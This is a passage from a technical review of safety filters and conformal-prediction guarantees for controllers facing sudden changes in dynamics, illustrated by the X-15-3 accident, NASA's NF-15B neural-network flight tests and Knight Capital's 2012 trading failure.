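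A single violation can destroy a machine, and the stronger correction comes only after it. With the settings of the valley test and a target of 10%, the theorem permits up to ten violations of the highest possible cost in a run. The tests also changed the dynamics every 5 to 50 steps, while the method calculated its threshold from the last 200 scores. Each calculation therefore included errors from several regimes, so the interval already allowed for changes of the usual size. When a vehicle has run for an hour under a constant push and the push then jumps, its recent scores include no such errors.

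### Learned filters and adaptive shields

Huriot and colleagues use ACI where even the safety function is learned. Their simulated cars receive only images, and a neural network estimates a safety value for each state and action, which is meant to be negative if the system can no longer avoid failure. After each step, the filter recalculates the value from the new image and records how much too high the earlier estimate was. It subtracts the ACI threshold from its next estimate, and if the result is too low, it switches from the ordinary controller to a learned safe policy.

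The guarantee is that, in the long run, the ordinary controller takes actions that lead to a learned safety value below the chosen limit on at most a fraction δ of all steps. It does not cover collisions, because the learned value may be wrong and the safe policy is not certified to be safe. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

In 1,000-step runs with a simulated car among obstacles, the safety value was negative for 140 steps with a fixed limit and 20 steps with ACI and a 10% target. The car reached 1.2 goals per run with the fixed limit, 0.8 with ACI, and 5.9 without any filter. In a simpler driving test, random disturbances to speed and steering reduced safety, and ACI again did better than the fixed limit. But the disturbances followed the same distribution throughout each run, so neither test included an abrupt change in the dynamics.

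In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) change the dynamics, but only between episodes. At the start of each episode, they draw new values for gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia, which the learning agent cannot observe. A model estimates the new dynamics as a weighted sum of pretrained functions and updates the weights as data arrive. When the robot nears a hazard, a shield samples several actions, predicts the result of each, and subtracts a conformal error bound from the predicted distance to the hazard. It then picks one of the actions with the largest remaining distance.

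Their theorem limits the long-run violation rate to

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ reflects how often the shield finds no action that passes. With δ = 2%, the limit is 2% if a passing action always exists and 100% if none ever does. The theorem assumes that the error bound holds with probability 1 − δ at every step, whereas ACI ensures this only on average. For a limit on a long-run rate, the difference may not matter much. For the second after a jump, it is decisive.

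In simulations with parameters outside the training range, the shield combined with a modified training objective balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, but took 5% to 45% more computing time. However, the system collects calibration data during the first 100 steps of every episode and does not apply the conformal bound until they are over. These steps come just after the dynamics change, so the episode averages include a period that the bound does not cover. If the dynamics jumped in the middle of an episode, the calibration data and the estimated weights would also mix the old and new dynamics.

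### Shifts that the controller causes

The data can also change while the dynamics stay the same. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that takes its error band from recorded runs. A new band changes the filter's commands, which take the system to other states. The model may be less accurate there, in which case the band from the earlier runs no longer holds.

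In one example, the model has the sign of the command wrong. The filter uses a 90% error bound calculated from recorded runs, all of which are safe. The resulting margin makes the filter issue strong commands in the direction the model predicts is safe, and every run with the filter leaves the safe set.

Their solution is to treat a whole run as one data point and score it by the largest model error during that run. Before updating the filter, they calculate how much the update could increase this score and add that amount, M, to the threshold. With high confidence in the calibration data, the new filter keeps the system in the safe set for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is much stronger than one on a long-run average because it covers every moment of a fixed-length run.

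The designer can limit M because the controller's own update causes the shift, and its size is known before it takes effect. The designer can't calculate the size of a jump in the dynamics beforehand, so M would always have to include the largest possible jump. The vehicle would then rest no closer to the wall than under the worst-case filter.

One of their simulations also shows that an error bound can fail without a safety violation. In a maze with 17 obstacles, a filter calibrated only once had a valid error bound in 67% of runs, against a target of 90%, while their own method had one in 99.8%. Both methods kept the system safe in every run.

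### Measuring safety just after a change

A test of these methods should show what happens immediately after a jump, which an average over a long period can fail to show. Suppose a machine is outside the safe set for 40 of the first 50 steps after every jump and stays safe for the next 950. Every jump leads to a violation, and the violation rate is 80% over the first 50 steps, but it is only 4% over all 1,000.

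Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to measure the period just after a change. The paper tests a method that compares how fast conditions are expected to change with how fast the learner can adapt safely. A neural network summarises recent driving data as a point in an abstract space, and a second network forecasts how far this point will move. The method uses earlier runs to calculate how large a movement the learner has usually handled with few violations. If the forecast movement is larger than this, the method penalises risky actions during learning, and a shield blocks more of them.

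The test was a simulated motorway merge in which the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic changed. The early-violation rate, which is the share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after each change, was 0.069 for an ordinary learner and 0.044 for the full method.

This does not show that the method made the period after a change safer. At every step, the simulation kept the current traffic regime with a probability of one half, so a regime lasted two steps on average. The 1,000 steps after a change therefore contained about 500 further changes, and the early-violation rate was practically an average over the whole run. For the ordinary learner, the rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change was 0.070, almost the same as the early rate. Even in the setting with the least frequent changes, a regime lasted only 100 steps on average. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows contain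 further changes and that the metric does not describe recovery from an isolated one.

The published figures also conflict with their definitions. Peak risk is the highest violation rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps, so it cannot be lower than the early rate, which is an average over some of those periods. Yet with the shield alone, the peak is 0.034 and the early rate is 0.051.

A better measure in the same paper is the probability of a violation as a function of the time since the last change. But when regimes last two steps on average, only about one step in a thousand comes ten or more steps after a change, so the curve provides little information about recovery. An informative test needs long periods without changes, jumps when the system is close to a violation, and observation after each jump for about as long as the unprotected window. It should report the share of jumps that lead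 to any violation. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 1% requires about 300 jumps without a violation.

Limiting a system by how fast it can adapt can help when a change is forecastable, such as denser traffic ahead, but not when the change is abrupt and unannounced. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes an earlier version of this idea that averaged 1.6 violations, compared with 4.8 under fixed constraints. In that test, the method read current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so there was no detection delay. Tomashevskiy warns that the constraints may be wrong after abrupt or previously unseen changes.

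### What a guarantee local in time would require

A guarantee for the moments after a change would have the form

P( a violation within m steps of a change at time T ) ≤ δ for every T

Conformal prediction alone cannot guarantee a low miss rate right after the change, because the threshold in use at time T comes entirely from the old regime. To reset the threshold after an alarm for a miss rate of 1%, the method needs at least 99 scores from the new regime, which the vehicle takes two seconds to collect. With fewer scores, the threshold is infinite. A stricter target is to keep the total probability of a miss over the next 100 steps below 1%. If we bound that total by adding up the risks, each step may contribute only 0.01%, which requires 9,999 scores, or 200 seconds. A fallback controller would have to protect the vehicle in the meantime.

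One could also adapt the whole-run scores of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues by treating each past jump as one data point. The score would be the distance the vehicle lost between the jump and the end of the unprotected window. With 99 recorded jumps, the largest loss is a valid 1% threshold. A vehicle that always keeps at least this distance from the wall survives the next jump with at least 99% probability. This guarantee doesn't require a formula for the detection delay.

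This works only if the next jump is exchangeable with the recorded ones and the vehicle responds to it with the same filter and detector. A fleet of delivery drones that drop similar parcels every day could collect such a record. For a rare fault, 99 examples may not exist, and for a new kind of fault there are none.

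## What have sudden changes done to real aircraft and software?

Official reports detail what happened to two research aircraft and a brokerage firm after sudden changes. The third X-15 broke up in 1967 after electrical noise disrupted its adaptive control system. NASA simulated failures on an F-15 in flight to test whether a neural network could compensate for them. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a faulty software update. None of these systems used a learned barrier function, so the cases illustrate how unprotected windows arise but are not evidence of how well learned safety filters work.

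### The adaptive gain of the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and on some flights it climbed out of the atmosphere. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of those climbs. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gain, which determines how far the surfaces move to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. On the third, a system called the MH-96 adjusted the gain automatically.

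The MH-96 adjusted its gain without measuring airspeed or air pressure, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly at a known frequency, which meant the loop was close to instability. If the oscillation exceeded a preset size, the system lowered the gain again. In a simulator, it coped with aerodynamic changes that made the aircraft unflyable without it. NASA considered the third X-15 superior to the other two for flights out of the atmosphere.

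However, the oscillation was only indirect evidence about the aircraft, and the system could set the gain wrongly in two ways. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* reports that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contained the same frequency, so the system lowered the gain too far. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the system raised the gain too far. On two other flights, an excessive gain contributed to a brief loss of roll control.

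### The last flight

Both errors occurred on November 15, 1967, when Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to about 260,000 feet. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment starts to disturb the electrical system |
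| 10:33:05 | Adams begins to steer with the manual rocket controls |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells Adams that the flight is in "real good shape" |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces start to swing back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

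The electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gain down. This would have mattered little in dense air, but at high altitude the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 switched automatic control of them on when the gain rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%. Automatic control was therefore off most of the time above the atmosphere, and the cockpit had no indicator to show this. Adams took over the rockets by hand but apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft sideways to its flight path. It then began to spin.

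During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation hid the signal that would normally have lowered the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the control surfaces became more effective and the gain should have dropped, but it stayed too high. The surfaces then swung through 20° at their top speed of 26° per second, completing a full cycle about every 1.5 seconds. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after this oscillation started, and 3 minutes and 47 seconds after the electrical disturbance.

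The abrupt disturbance corrupted the data the controller relied on but did not change the aircraft's dynamics. The dynamics changed quickly but continuously during the descent, when the system could not adapt.

### How analysts divide the causes

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The control system was only one of its causes. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the oscillating surfaces, but they trace the accident to much earlier causes. Managers had not required tests of the experiment under flight conditions, and Adams received no warning of the malfunctions from the aircraft or ground control. They conclude that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the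 first clear signs of trouble. Switching off the MH-96 when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

According to Thompson and Welsh, faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final loss of control. But they also blame the adaptive system, because it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) focus on how interaction between the controller and the aircraft might have caused the instability. According to their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a sudden change in the actuators altered the aircraft's dynamics so that they no longer matched the designers' assumptions, and adjusting the gains was not enough to restore stability. To test this, they simulated the disturbance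 as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path and entered a spinning dive, and the gains began to oscillate. With a modern adaptive controller, which also adjusts for coupling between the axes and for actuators at their limits, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre.

This shows only that a sudden actuator fault could have caused a similar accident. In NASA's accounts, the disturbance lowered the gains and disabled the rockets, with no mention of a surface losing 80% of its effect. The simulation also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin, which Dydek and colleagues attribute to piloting techniques outside their model. Their new controller accounts for a limit on how far the surfaces can move, but the real surfaces had reached the limit on how fast they could move. The 2008 paper's claim that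 a modern controller would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

### A neural network in an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System tested a learning controller in flight with deliberate, sudden failures. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small wings in front of the main ones. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft respond like a reference model with good handling. Three small neural networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to its commands and updated their weights 80 times a second to reduce the remaining error. Like L1 adaptive control, the networks responded to the error without identifying its cause.

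*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the first type of failure. The software froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. It held the surface at its current trim position or at an offset of 2° or 4°. A command to raise or lower the nose then had only half its usual effect on pitch and also made the aircraft roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position, from 1 (best) to 10.

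| Condition | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen at trim, no network | 5, later 3 | 4 |
| Frozen at trim, with network | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| Offset of 2°, no network | 3 | 3 |
| Offset of 2°, with network | 2 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| Offset of 4°, no network | 3 | 3 |
| Offset of 4°, with network | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

The networks brought no consistent improvement. In one of pilot A's flights, they made the aircraft more responsive in pitch and reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. In two of pilot B's flights, they led to a roll oscillation in which the pilot's corrections kept the aircraft rocking. The pilots also adapted, which left less for the networks to improve. Without help from the networks, pilot A rated the same failure 5 on the first attempt and 3 on a later day, where a lower rating is better.

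The second type of failure suddenly made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives a real example of such a change, an aircraft lost in 1984 when its wings changed sweep without the matching transfer of fuel. On the F-15, the canards normally moved with the angle of the oncoming air to balance the aircraft. To create this failure, the software multiplied that movement by a factor between 1 (normal) and −1.75. Without the networks, the aircraft would become unstable if the stabilator control loop lost about 46% of its gain at a factor of −0.5, or 7% at −1.75.

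With the networks, the aircraft was more stable after this failure and followed the reference model better. But the networks' weights did not settle, and further manoeuvres kept changing them. By the time of the report, the pilots had flown with the networks only up to a factor of −1.5, because the team first tested each setting without the networks.

### Safeguards on the network

The engineers added safeguards in case the networks learned incorrectly. Every weight had a fixed limit, which restricted how much a network could change the commands. The networks ran on a separate research computer, while the flight-critical computers enforced their own limits and monitored safety, much as in the Simplex architecture. Each network also stopped adapting when errors were small enough to fall within a dead zone. The engineers set the dead zones at 120% of the largest errors they saw in simulations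 of moderately aggressive flight without failures.

The dead zones contributed to pilot B's roll oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the unusual roll response mainly to one weight in the pitch network, and found that a larger weight in the roll network would have corrected it. But formation flying consists mostly of pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the roll network learned nothing from them. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to harmless errors. Lowering a detector's alarm threshold involves the same tradeoff.

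Learning also depended on how the pilot flew. In a typical flight, the pitch weights changed when the failure began, and again almost 50 seconds later, when the pilot started to fly more aggressively. A safety filter that treated the first set of weights as final would have underestimated how much the network still had to learn.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the router's failure in its legal order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

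The fault had existed for years. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold for each order, but did not retest Power Peg. Without this count, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused a software switch, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. On August 1, seven servers processed the new type of order correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders.

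The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The unprotected window was long even though the signs appeared early. An internal system sent the first of 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg at about 8:01, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened at 9:30. Employees then spent nearly all of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it.

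In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the failure worse by leaving the old Power Peg code active on them too. Software teams often return to an earlier version when something fails, but here that was safe only if the new code was the problem. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

### Why distance from the edge buys no time in software

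A safety margin gives a detector time to raise an alarm only if h falls at a limited rate, as the vehicle's gap to the wall does. In software, the rate often has no limit. A single command can delete an entire database or place an order of any size, so the state can jump from far inside the safe set to far outside it in one step, and no finite margin gives the detector enough time.

Software can also be harder to learn from data. A Gaussian process (GP) assumes that similar states lead to similar results, but in Knight's router a single flag determined which of two unrelated programs ran. Data from the seven correctly updated servers gave no evidence about the eighth, just as data from dry road give no evidence about ice elsewhere.

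Knight's positions grew over 45 minutes rather than in one jump, but still far faster than people could respond. One internal account that collected many of the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million. Knight's total positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, enough to exceed that limit in less than a second. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, so employees had to watch the positions on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

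A check on each action can protect the system without an alarm. Let Q be the number of shares a customer has ordered, F the number already traded, and O the number in orders that the router has sent but the market has not yet filled. The remaining allowance is

h = Q − F − O

and the router may send a new order for q shares only if q ≤ h. Sending the order reduces h by q, so h cannot fall below zero. When the market fills an order, its shares move from O to F and h stays the same, and a cancelled order increases h. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router has traded 600, and 300 are in open orders, the next order can be for at most 100.

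This is a barrier condition for a system that changes in steps. It needs no margin and no model of the software that proposes the orders, because the effect of each order on h is simple arithmetic. The proof holds however that software changes, provided the counts are correct, every order passes through the check, and the check stays unchanged.

Knight had lost this protection because the count was part of the code that changed. Another part of its system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The SEC also criticises Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

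The check also has to limit the right quantity. Knight limited the price of individual orders, but this limit did not apply to the 212 orders involved. Even if it had, it would not have stopped millions of unwanted orders at acceptable prices. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block duplicate and erroneous orders, as well as orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

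Like the worst-case filter, fixed limits are a hindrance when nothing is wrong, because they also block large orders that a customer intended. They also limit only the quantity they check. A cap on Knight's positions would have limited how much it held, but its loss would still have depended on share prices, which checks on orders can't control.

Limits on each action work especially well for a broker because rejecting an order leaves the broker's position unchanged. An aircraft keeps moving when its controller withholds a command, and it may need a large command to recover. In the F-15 tests, one of the controller's pitch weights reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have improved pitch control.
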